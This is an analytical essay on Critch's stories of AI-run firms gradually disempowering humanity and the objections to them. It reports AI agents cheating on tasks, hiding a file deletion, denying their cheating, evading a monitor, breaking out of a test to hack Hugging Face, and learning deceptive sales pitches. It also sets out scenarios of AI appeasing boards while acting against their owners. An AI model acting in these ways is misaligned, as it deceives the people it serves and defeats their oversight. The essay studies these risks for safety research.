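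Critch relied on Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI strategy, for the claim that shared values make cooperation easier. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that companies stop growing partly because people are expensive to coordinate. Because employees have their own aims, a company must monitor them, negotiate with them and put up with office politics, and these costs rise faster than the number of staff. A company whose workers were all AI systems loyal to its chief executive would avoid nearly all of these costs and could grow far larger. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the entire economy. He thought some countries might nationalize all their productive resources and put them under a single AI to outcompete the rest.

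Dai's argument is strong for large organizations, but it does not apply well to the Production Web. The savings Dai describes come from having one set of values throughout an organization, but the companies in Critch's stories have different owners who compete for profit. Taken to its conclusion, the argument leads to one giant company or state, which is the opposite of a multipolar future.

A company whose AI workers all cared about human welfare would save just as much on office politics as one whose AI workers all had ruthless values. Critch added that simple values, such as a desire for power, take over more easily because values that are hard to express tend to get lost when people bargain badly. Christiano regarded that as a completely different claim, and it does need its own support.

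The general worry is older than Critch's post. AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, so they could compete so fiercely for resources that human values disappear. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) traces this worry to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which Critch also cites. The author considers the essay foundational but concedes that nobody has much idea what a world of many AI systems would look like in practice.

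### From competition to acceptance

Critch said that the members of A′, one of his two cultures, didn't value humanity's survival, but their technology was aligned with them. This differs significantly from the check-in example, in which every board would have liked to slow down. His 2024 essay on industrial dehumanization goes further and makes such people central.

In the essay, Critch estimates a 35% chance of extinction from an early loss of control and a 50% chance from the gradual handover of the economy, which leaves humanity a 15% chance of survival. The two figures don't overlap, because he counts an automated economy that follows from an initial loss of control in the 35%. He places 40 of the 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040.

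Both of his earlier estimates were much lower, although the categories differed slightly from those of 2024. In April 2021, he gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into an "involuntary human extinction event" this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. He is also far more pessimistic than most of his colleagues. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%.

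In the 2024 version, Critch calls the process "effectively consensual" for at least a small part of humanity, so the word "involuntary" no longer fits. The 1% to 10% who would tolerate it expect machines to replace humanity within our lifetimes and accept that, an attitude he calls "successionism". People can hold this attitude and work together without sharing a motive. Some care only about their own goals or those of their group, while others think humanity deserves to be replaced, or regard AI systems as its children.

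Critch bases the range on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, and thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with human extinction in the service of other goals. Such people exist, and one example is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015. But AI developers are an unusual group, and one researcher's conversations with them are poor evidence about people in general. AI developers matter out of proportion to their numbers if they build and control the systems that run the economy, and Critch's argument would be stronger if he confined it to them.

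Competition still matters in this version, because a small minority can't hand over the world's economy unless it gains power along the way. For the people who accept replacement to go from 5% of the world's wealth to half of it in ten years, their wealth would have to grow about 34% a year relative to everyone else's. They would need a very large commercial advantage, or control of something that everyone else depends on. One reader of the essay objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. This reader saw too little agreement that the danger is real and on what would prevent it, and thought AI could help with both.

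The 2024 argument combines competition with some people's aims, which solves a problem that competition alone had left open. In the check-in example, everyone means well, but Critch has to defend calling the AI obedient while it drifts away from its board's wishes. In the later version, the AI can be perfectly obedient because some of its owners don't mind what happens to everyone else. But some participants now knowingly accept the disaster, which makes it less surprising and easier to blame on someone.

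His proposed remedy also reflects both causes. He wants to strengthen industries that serve people and have no use to machines, such as health care, farming and education, and he has co-founded a health care company. Businesses that depend on human customers would have a commercial reason to lobby for keeping humans alive, and he hopes they would also make replacing humans less appealing. When a reader asked how people could protect these industries without economic, political or military power, Critch agreed that they couldn't, and that people would have to keep some of that power to survive at all.

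## The objection that truly obedient AI would prevent the outcome

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano wrote that a company whose AI faithfully serves its owners has no obvious reason to be slower than a ruthless competitor. It can replace its managers, close deals in seconds and buy from other automated companies, then spend what it earns on whatever its owners want. He asked at what stage such a firm would use its resources against its own shareholders. He argued that competition might explain why companies produce and save so much, but not what people do with the proceeds.

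At the end of the story, people are running out of food, water and oxygen, yet the factories still get electricity and building materials, so something is working to secure those supplies. Christiano expected an obedient AI to put the same effort into securing what its owners need to live. He asked Critch to describe concretely how that would fail, which is harder to do when the factories are still being supplied.

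Christiano could think of two explanations. The obedient chief executives might have handed control to successors that didn't care about the owners, which would be an ordinary alignment failure. Or they might still care, but spend less and less on people because their companies would otherwise fail. For the second explanation, he asked what the companies were trading away, and why they couldn't accumulate resources in much the same way while letting shareholders decide how to use them.

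Critch answered by pointing to the board that gives up its check-ins, but Christiano saw an AI that merely keeps its board content as a standard case of misalignment. His test, which he also used on the podcast AXRP (2021), was whether an AI is trying to do what its owner wants. An AI fails this test if it behaves well only when its owner can check and understands that its other actions will lead to the owner's death. He compared such an AI to someone who takes your belongings and won't return them unless you check so often that they can't get anything done.

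He also asked why an obedient chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board, since the outcome would be catastrophic for the firm as well. Critch replied that the board had already told the AI to move faster, so they no longer met often enough to have that conversation. But an AI that can negotiate with hundreds of suppliers in a day would have time to warn its directors in writing, even without a meeting. In Critch's example the AI does give a warning, at least about its own decisions, so a more honest AI wouldn't have changed the outcome.

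Christiano's strongest charge was that the AI systems in the story could do something much better for their owners, know this, and don't care. But the story describes few individual decisions, and Christiano admitted that this made it hard to say which decisions were misaligned. When Kosoy made a similar charge, Critch asked whether she was inferring it from the bad ending or from something a particular system did. The owners' deaths are good evidence that something served them badly, but don't show whether the AI systems or the agreements between the owners were at fault.

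Christiano still wasn't confident that companies would be safe. He thought people would often be reasonably happy with misaligned AI that appeared to do a good job, pleased the board and passed the best human audits, so commercial incentives might never produce AI that was obedient enough. He disagreed with Critch about what would cause the disaster, and therefore about what researchers should work on.

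### Share value and shareholders' interests

Christiano had asked how companies would lose the goal of benefiting their shareholders. The commenter who distinguished a company's value from its owners' interests replied that they doubted companies have that goal now. They described companies that poison their owners' towns or destroy their owners' other investments. They also described a company that makes its customers dependent on it and then exploits them. The company's shares rise, but a shareholder who is also a customer can lose more than they gain.

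Suppose a pension fund owns 10% of each of two competing companies, and the first can gain $20 million by destroying $100 million of the second's value. The fund would gain $2 million on one holding and lose $10 million on the other, for a net loss of $8 million. An AI that obeyed an order to maximize the first company's share price would still go ahead.

The AI would do this harm without drifting from its instructions, but only if it followed them literally. An AI obedient in Christiano's sense would try to do what the fund wanted, and might notice that the fund owned both companies. It would still have to know whose wishes counted, because the fund's may differ from those of the board, the founder or a shareholder who owns only the first company.

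Companies can abandon their founders' goals even when AI plays no part. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and lax legal limits. Its example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, but Microsoft and the company's staff got him reinstated. The episode suggests that a board's formal authority may have little effect when investors and employees disagree with it.

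But neglecting a social mission is far less extreme than letting shareholders suffocate. Christiano pointed out that the companies in the story don't maximize profit in the normal sense, because no real resources reach the shareholders. The difference between share value and shareholders' interests can explain a good deal of harm along the way, but not why owners who can see that they are about to die would leave the instruction unchanged.

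### Asking the AI to solve the problem

Kosoy thought the management software in the stories was misaligned with its own users, and so failed in the usual way. But she saw two reasons a world of many AI systems could need additional research. AI systems with different owners might interact in ways that left all the owners worse off. Obedient AI might also have to compete with disobedient AI already in use, so it would need to be obedient without being less capable. She suspected that nobody could meet that requirement in its strictest form, and that obedient systems would need a significant head start.

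She proposed leaving the problem of cooperation to the AI. If researchers can build AI that does what its owner wants, the owner can ask it to design a successor that is better at making agreements. The first systems would also have a reason to change themselves if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. For example, if a firm would gain 100 from an agreement with a rival and it costs 2 to become capable of making one, the change is worthwhile whenever the rival has a greater than 2% chance of becoming capable too.

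Another reader described how this might look in a company. The automated chief executive tells its board what is likely to go wrong if the world keeps accelerating, proposes a plan for slowing down, and starts negotiating with other companies, many of whose AI systems have independently reached the same conclusion. Critch had already mentioned in passing that antitrust law can hinder such negotiations by discouraging rival boards from bargaining with each other.

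A more general doubt came from a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues on how people could lose control of society bit by bit without any AI seizing power. He wasn't sure whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might compete to commit first, so that the others had to give way. A state with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because it feared losing out later.

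Neither side has done much to prove its case. Kosoy found it plausible that obedient AI would handle cooperation, and said the question needed more research. Her proposal also can't help with agreements that people need before they have obedient AI. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the 2021 discussion, thought the more important coordination problems would arise at that earlier stage, among the humans developing the technology.

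### Advisers that tell the truth

Shulman's own objection requires only that the AI be honest enough not to lie blatantly to its owner about the coming extermination of humanity. The AI wouldn't have to design an agreement. Governments and large companies would then hear from their own advisers that unregulated competition was likely to kill their leaders along with everyone else. Shulman expected the leading states to act on this warning and believed they had the power to do so. He thought reasonably effective obedience would eliminate most of the risk. He allowed that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but considered this unlikely.

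A reader tested this objection with a story about a war. Several governments let AI systems make their military decisions because they mistakenly believe the systems are good at it. Each system is trying to help its own side. The systems sincerely recommend threats that take effect automatically, and they assure their governments that this won't lead to catastrophe. Then something triggers the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene.

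Shulman doubted that governments would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that were so bad at them. He argued that an AI capable enough to be given that much control should also be able to forecast the danger, so a disaster shouldn't come as much of a surprise. The reader replied that leaders might see AI outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume it was equally good at this one.

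The exchange shows that honesty isn't enough, because an AI can only warn people about what it foresees. This limit matters less for the Production Web than for a war that is over in hours, because the companies take years to use up farmland and drinking water, and people can measure both. An honest adviser could miss the start of the trend, but only a remarkably incompetent one would miss the rest of it.

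Leaders would also have to listen to good advice, and another participant in the later debate asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers, or follow their advice, when better ones are available. An adviser may also be unable to help with the remedy. One commenter imagined an AI telling its user that people were gradually losing power and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. The AI then declines to explain how to bring about the reform, because its government-aligned overseers would object, and offers mental health advice instead.

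### Davidson's argument about who loses power

Tom Davidson, another AI risk researcher, renewed the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and his colleagues. He agreed with much of the paper, and thought that once companies and governments no longer need people's labor, most people could lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it from them. But unless AI is misaligned, he saw no reason why everyone would lose influence. He thought the people who own the capital and run the leading states and AI companies would keep their power and probably gain more.

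Davidson asked how competition would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI laboratories. He argued that only a few dozen people control these institutions, few enough to reach an agreement, and that they could consult truthful AI assistants, which would tell them that their current actions were leading to disaster. He guessed that the disempowerment of all humans in a world with solved alignment was ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

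Davidson was writing about the 2025 paper, but his argument also applies to Critch's stories. He would expect the directors of the Production Web companies to do well, because obedient AI protects the person it obeys. People with no shares, no position of power and no capable AI of their own would depend on the goodwill of those who had them. If Davidson is right, Critch's mechanism could still ruin most people's lives without causing extinction.

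Davidson also doubted that AI would stay partly obedient for long. The gradual-loss argument is most distinctive if, for years, AI is good enough not to seize power but too unreliable to look after its owners. In that time, companies could have millions of AI researchers work on the problem, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the AI was obedient enough to make some progress, each improvement would help with the next. Otherwise, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI that seeks power. Critch had doubted in 2021 that systems which start out nearly aligned would improve in this way. Davidson allowed for an exception in which the AI neither sabotages the research nor has a motive to help with it.

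#### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson then tried to defend the view he had criticized. He began with a world in which AI doesn't seek power but is somewhat misaligned. About 20 leading AI companies are spread over several competing regions, and hundreds more companies adapt their products. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI that puts part of its effort into its own aims. People adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that they have no right to judge an AI for wanting to make paperclips. In the end, a person's AI systems may pass on a tiny amount of value to their owner and divert more than 99% to things that no human cares about.

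Some people see what is happening, but they tend to disapprove of the industry, so they start fewer AI companies and their share of the economy shrinks. Governments fail to agree on a joint project because they can't check each other's AI. To verify that a foreign system will keep a promise, an inspecting AI would have to examine all of that system's code and training data. The foreign government refuses because it can't verify that the inspector won't pass on its secrets.

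That version still relies on disobedient AI. Davidson then asked whether the same thing could happen if researchers had solved alignment, and argued that it could. In his scenario, people like AI that flatters them, their choices and their political side. Truthful AI can also embarrass the company that sells it, for instance by describing the harm its products do, so developers stop offering it. A company may not want to admit this even to itself, in which case its own staff and owners also lose access to truthful AI. Governments prefer AI that justifies the policies they need in order to compete. As a result, no adviser mentions the catastrophe as it approaches.

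This is the best reply to Shulman, because it explains how there could be no honest adviser even though developers know how to build one. Davidson considered the case coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but he still didn't think it was very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies have strong reasons of their own to want the truth, and a company can use a truthful model internally without selling it.

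#### Replies from the paper's co-authors

Kulveit agreed that the danger would disappear if "aligned" meant that AI carries out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole. But people usually mean something closer to AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Kulveit believed that such AI could still leave people without power. Davidson disagreed, and said that he would then worry much less about people gradually losing power than about AI that seeks power.

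Kulveit also expected an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. British tax collectors work in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Likewise, if a government's AI systems serve the state in general, the humans in office may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Companies face the same choice, since an AI that serves "the company" could be serving the directors, the shareholders or the business as a going concern.

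One reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power through gradual, peaceful change. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, others overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to their predecessors. This history looks more like a violent takeover followed by peaceful surrenders than the process the paper describes. Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals.

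Another co-author suggested that owners might foresee losing control to their AI and accept it. Someone could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI would take over their domain and do as it liked. Those who took such a deal would gain a short-term advantage, which would pressure people with longer horizons to do the same. The AI in this example does what its owner agreed to, so the example counters Davidson's claim. However, the co-author's main worry was that competition would stop people from using safe AI even after researchers had worked out how to build it, because he expected it to perform much worse than unsafe AI. In that case, the AI that does the damage is misaligned.

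### How much of the dispute is about words

Some of the disagreement in 2021 was about terminology. Critch would have called the companies in his story "imperfectly aligned", but he was happy to use Christiano's preferred term, "misaligned". A few days after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written some months earlier. In it, he made alignment somewhat harder and society more competent than he expected, and things still ended badly. One commenter thought the only difference between the two stories was that Critch called the AI aligned in some sense and Christiano called it misaligned.

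Rohin Shah, who summarized both stories for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought they were very similar and that each required both an alignment failure and a coordination failure. He thought neither story would be very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe. Critch agreed. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do more good by working on alignment, but he thought this difference mattered much less than which subject a researcher found more interesting.

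Whatever words people use, two factual questions remain: whether a company's owner ends up worse off when its AI acts faster without review, and whether the owner would know. The answer to the first depends on the comparison, because a board that skips reviews may do worse than if every company kept them but better than if it were the only one to keep them. The following table shows what the board gains or loses when its rivals have already stopped reviewing.

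| Effect of also skipping reviews | Does the owner understand where this leads? | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Owner gains | Yes | The boards have failed to agree |
| Owner gains | No | The AI hasn't given a warning, or didn't foresee the danger |
| Owner loses | Yes | Nothing lasting, because the board can bring back reviews |
| Owner loses | No | The AI is serving its owner badly and nobody has noticed |

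Christiano's remedy, a more obedient AI, would make no difference in Critch's later check-in example. In the original story, however, the directors don't understand where things are heading because they can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and better AI could help them. Christiano therefore has the better account of the original story.

The commenter who found the two stories so similar still saw a practical difference in what Critch and Christiano would do about AI that honestly pursues a slightly wrong target, such as a complicated measure of profit or approval. Critch thought people could sometimes keep such systems in check with monitoring, better institutions and less competitive pressure. Christiano, on this reading, thought correcting the target was nearly always easier. The commenter regarded Christiano's story as evidence against relying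 on vigilance, because vigilance works for a while in that story and then fails.

### How obedient AI was in late 2026

The objections assume truly obedient AI, which developers had not reliably produced by December 2026. That month, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and it covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

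Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A manager who looked only at the free space would have been satisfied, so this is a small version of Christiano's AI that keeps the board content.

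If a company gave Astra 10,000 tasks and the 0.8% rate held, the model would cheat on about 80 of them. The company's tasks might offer more or fewer temptations than Gray Swan's.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report on Gray Swan's results by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, mentions the incident. It also mentions Anthropic research published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

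The evidence is worse for Shulman on the separate question of whether an owner would know. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit it when asked. The institute detected the cheating by having a separate AI read through each model's reasoning and actions and flag anything that broke the rules or went outside the task. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. A company could use a similar monitor on its own AI, but this is a form of review, and Critch's boards are under pressure to do without review.

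Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't always stop it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking challenges, with and without instructions to solve them legitimately. The strictest instructions cut cheating by about three-quarters, but several models still cheated, and a few cheated more. The models had often looked up published solutions, so their pass rates overstated their skill.

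These tests involve short tasks with checkable rules, and a model that cheats on a hacking challenge might still warn its owner about a threat to human life. But they do show that companies were selling models that disobeyed clear instructions. Christiano had expected this, since he doubted that commercial incentives would be enough to prevent it. It also fits Critch's view that companies use a system once it is reliable enough for their own purposes. The range from 0.8% to 62.8% suggests that developers can do much better than the worst models on the market, but it doesn't show that customers will insist on it.

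## How much a firm gains by dropping human concerns

If customers don't insist on AI that looks after people, a company that wants it must bear the cost itself. How far the company falls behind depends on the size of that cost, which Christiano thought was very small. In his 2021 exchange with Critch, he imagined that everyone else saves 99% and he saves 95%, so he spends 5% and they spend 1%. He wrote that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, his share of it would have fallen by about half. He would still be thousands of times richer than when he started.

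Critch agreed that supporting humans costs very little in the long run, but he thought the advantage of ignoring human values would be larger in the early years of automation.

### Saving less and growing more slowly

Christiano didn't show his calculation, and the result depends on what he saves 95% of. Economists usually define a savings rate as a share of income. If everyone earns the same return, his wealth then grows 95/99 as fast as everyone else's, or about 96%. After the economy has grown 10,000-fold, his share of it is

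10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of what it was, a fall of 31%. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold for his share to halve.

If other people instead spend 1% of their wealth each time the economy doubles and he spends 5% of his, he loses less. An economy that grows 10,000-fold doubles about 13.3 times, so he keeps (0.95/0.99)^13.3 ≈ 0.58 of his share and loses 42%, which is closer to Christiano's figure. But if they all spent those percentages every year while the economy grew by 20% a year, the same growth would take about 50 years, and he would lose 88% of his share.

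On the usual definition, Christiano overstated the loss, so his argument is slightly stronger than he made it. But it works only if caring for people takes a few percent of a company's income, because a company that gave up a few percent of its assets each year would soon be far behind. Christiano also pointed out that taxes typically move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

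A gap in growth rates has a much larger effect. If one company grows 15% a year and its rival grows 20%, the slower company's size relative to its rival halves in about 16 years, by which time the rival has grown less than 20-fold. After about 50 years, when the rival has grown 10,000-fold, the slower company's relative size is 12% of what it was at the start.

The savings example and the growth example follow the same formula. If the leader has grown G-fold and the slower company's continuously compounded growth rate is a fraction k of the leader's, its size relative to the leader's is G^(k − 1). The value of k is 0.96 in Christiano's savings example, with savings as a share of income, and 0.77 in the growth example.

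### What human review slows down

Christiano's example is about how people use money they have already made, while Critch is worried about how fast companies make it. Human review affects both. If a company with $1 billion in revenue spends $5 million a year on reviewers' salaries, that is half of one percent of its revenue, a small cost of the kind Christiano had in mind. Critch is concerned instead with the time the company spends waiting for the reviewers.

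Review reduces a company's growth rate only if it comes between one round of investment and the next, so that every round takes longer. A company that does everything two days later than its rival, but grows at the same 20% a year, stays about 0.1% smaller. The table below assumes that a company would grow 20% a year without review and that review adds two days to each round.

| Length of a round without review | Annual growth with review | Time to fall to half the relative size |
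|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19.9% | about 700 years |
| 30 days | 18.6% | 61 years |
| 7 days | 15.2% | 17 years |
| 1 day | 6.3% | 6 years |

A company that builds power stations could spend two days reviewing every investment and still grow almost as fast. The same review would put a company that reinvests its earnings every week in roughly the position of the one that grows 15% while its rival grows 20%. It would slow the six-hour factories in version 1d of Critch's stories far more, because a two-day wait before each new factory would make every round nine times as long. The competitive advantage of dropping review therefore depends mostly on how fast companies can build things, and mines and power lines currently take years.

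### How quickly markets remove weaker firms

These calculations assume that a company with higher costs or slower decisions falls behind. Adam Shimi, the LessWrong reviewer unconvinced by the efficiency of the companies in the stories, doubted this, partly because customers can turn against a change. The payments company Klarna, for example, replaced some of its human customer service with AI, then began recruiting people again in 2025 after its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Shimi expected that more work on the stories could fix most of these problems.

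Economists have found large productivity differences between competing companies. In a 2011 review of productivity research, Chad Syverson reported that even within a narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India, the ratio was more than five to one. The less productive plants were still in business despite a disadvantage far greater than a few percent.

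Markets eventually remove weak producers, since less productive plants are more likely to close. This effect is stronger where customers can switch suppliers easily. In an earlier study of ready-mixed concrete, which spoils if a truck carries it too far, Syverson found fewer very unproductive plants in areas where builders had many suppliers nearby. An isolated plant could survive with higher costs. AI buyers that compare every supplier might remove some of this protection, but concrete would still be hard to transport over long distances.

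A company's own organization can also slow automation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They list regulation, professional norms, inertia and political resistance among the limits on its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which notes that where mistakes are dangerous, organizations often adopt AI methods decades after their invention, largely for safety reasons.

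The 2026 essay announces a new research organization and sets out its views. It doesn't measure how fast companies change, but it describes one relevant test, in which leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. Running a company is largely open-ended, so while that gap lasts, many companies will have a commercial reason to keep human managers.

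Companies' slowness to adopt AI protects people only while those companies keep their customers. A new company that uses AI managers from the start has no departments to reorganize, and it can grow without persuading any established company to change. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but it wouldn't change how the stories end unless they used that time.

### Whether fast offers beat good ones

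The preference for fast partners in Critch's stories would be at its most extreme if AI buyers took the first offer they received. A small delay would then matter much more, because a company with human reviewers would lose the whole order, however good its offer was.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated market they built mainly at Microsoft. Customers' AI agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, and businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. Each customer's agent had instructions to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

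The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, hired the first contractor to make an offer in 60% of cases and the third in only 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of businesses in the search results made little difference to the stronger models, so the advantage came from when an offer arrived.

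This is good evidence that speed decides between similar offers, but weaker evidence that a fast, bad offer beats a slow, good one. The businesses in the test of search order were identical, and if the competing proposals were as similar, a customer lost nothing by taking the first. Another result suggests that haste did hurt customers. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total benefit to customers fell 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. Their agents couldn't learn from experience, so a buyer that overpaid couldn't learn to wait for better offers.

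AI buyers do better when they see their options together. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels in 3,600 tasks based on 179 real properties in New York. Twenty-three of the models responded to differences between the hotels, and the more capable ones did so more consistently. The other five, all small models, picked the first hotel on the list at least 88% of the time. Preferences also differed between models, with GPT-5.4 spending an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini $393 on the same tasks.

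Kireyev didn't test offers that arrive at different times, but his results suggest an easy remedy, which is for the buyer to set a deadline and ask its AI to choose only after collecting all the offers. Many purchasing departments already handle sealed bids this way. With a three-day deadline, a supplier that needs two days for human review could compete on equal terms. Some bias toward the first offer listed would probably remain, since *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, still found a strong one. The buyer could reduce it by asking the AI again with the offers in a different order.

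Training can also help. In an experiment in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an AI seller received opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50 from three buyers. Before training, it pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50 and ignored the other two. That buyer could pay at most $25.40, while one of the others could have paid $40.11. After training, the seller quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three buyers before deciding which to pursue.

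An agent that settles too early loses its owner money, so competition gives companies a reason to correct this bias. The bias therefore can't reliably sustain the Production Web, which depends on speed remaining an advantage. Speed would remain an advantage where waiting is expensive, for example if a steelworks has run out of ore and its furnaces are idle.

An agent that wins the most orders may not help its company grow. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 11 leading models competed for customers whose preferences they couldn't see. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at winning customers, but models such as Claude Opus 4.6 made more profit. The best model earned less than a third of what it could have made with perfect hindsight. A fast company that sells too cheaply might have less to reinvest than a slower competitor with fewer customers.

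Markets made up entirely of AI agents don't yet look like the efficient economy in Critch's stories. In double auctions, where buyers and sellers both announce prices, human traders usually settle near the price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that AI agents did this less well than people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI agents took part more often than people had in the same experiment, but their trade was concentrated among fewer sellers. Some AI sellers kept trading at a loss, which a ruthless competitor would not do.

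#### Better models or tougher instructions

Anthropic has run two markets in which Claude agents traded real goods for its employees. In the earlier one, *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold personal belongings for employees in San Francisco for a week. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* describes four parallel versions, two of which mixed a stronger model, Opus 4.5, with a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. No human approved the deals while the market was running.

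VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the 69 participants' agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On average, sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item, around 12% of the average deal of about $22, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker model didn't clearly notice that they were doing worse. Owners who can't see a disadvantage have no reason to respond to it, even though the owners of better agents still gain money from it.

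In the later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent correctly predicted 61% of the time which of two books the owner preferred, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about what people wanted. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did.

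That finding supports Christiano's view. If a company gains more from a better model than from telling its AI to bargain differently, it can buy the better model to keep up and still have the AI serve people. But the markets were among colleagues, and nobody's business was at stake. They also compared ways of negotiating, and didn't include a company that stopped to review its agent's deals.

### Whether deception wins sales

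A company can also get ahead by misleading its customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied whether AI becomes less honest when it learns from competition for an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media.

For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for an electronic product, based on its real Amazon description. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different personalities, who read the pitches, gave their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' thoughts. The trained and original models then wrote competing pitches for products that neither had seen in training, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for false or misleading claims. In the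 other tasks, the models wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles.

In the headline results, sales rose 6.3% with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and vote share rose 4.9% with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

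The 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the original model, where equally good models would each win 50%. It does not measure revenue. The sales headline also combines results from two training methods, and the election headline combines results from two models. The table below groups the results by model, using the training method that includes customers' thoughts.

| Task and model | Gain over a 50% win rate | Messages with false or misleading claims |
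|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% before, 2.60% after |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% before, 1.27% after |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% before, 6.41% after |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% before, 7.23% after |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% before, 5.53% after |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% before, 4.79% after |

The well-known 14.0% is the increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the original and trained models had the same rate. The whole difference came from the other run, so it could easily be noise. The increase for Qwen on social media is much larger and appeared in every run.

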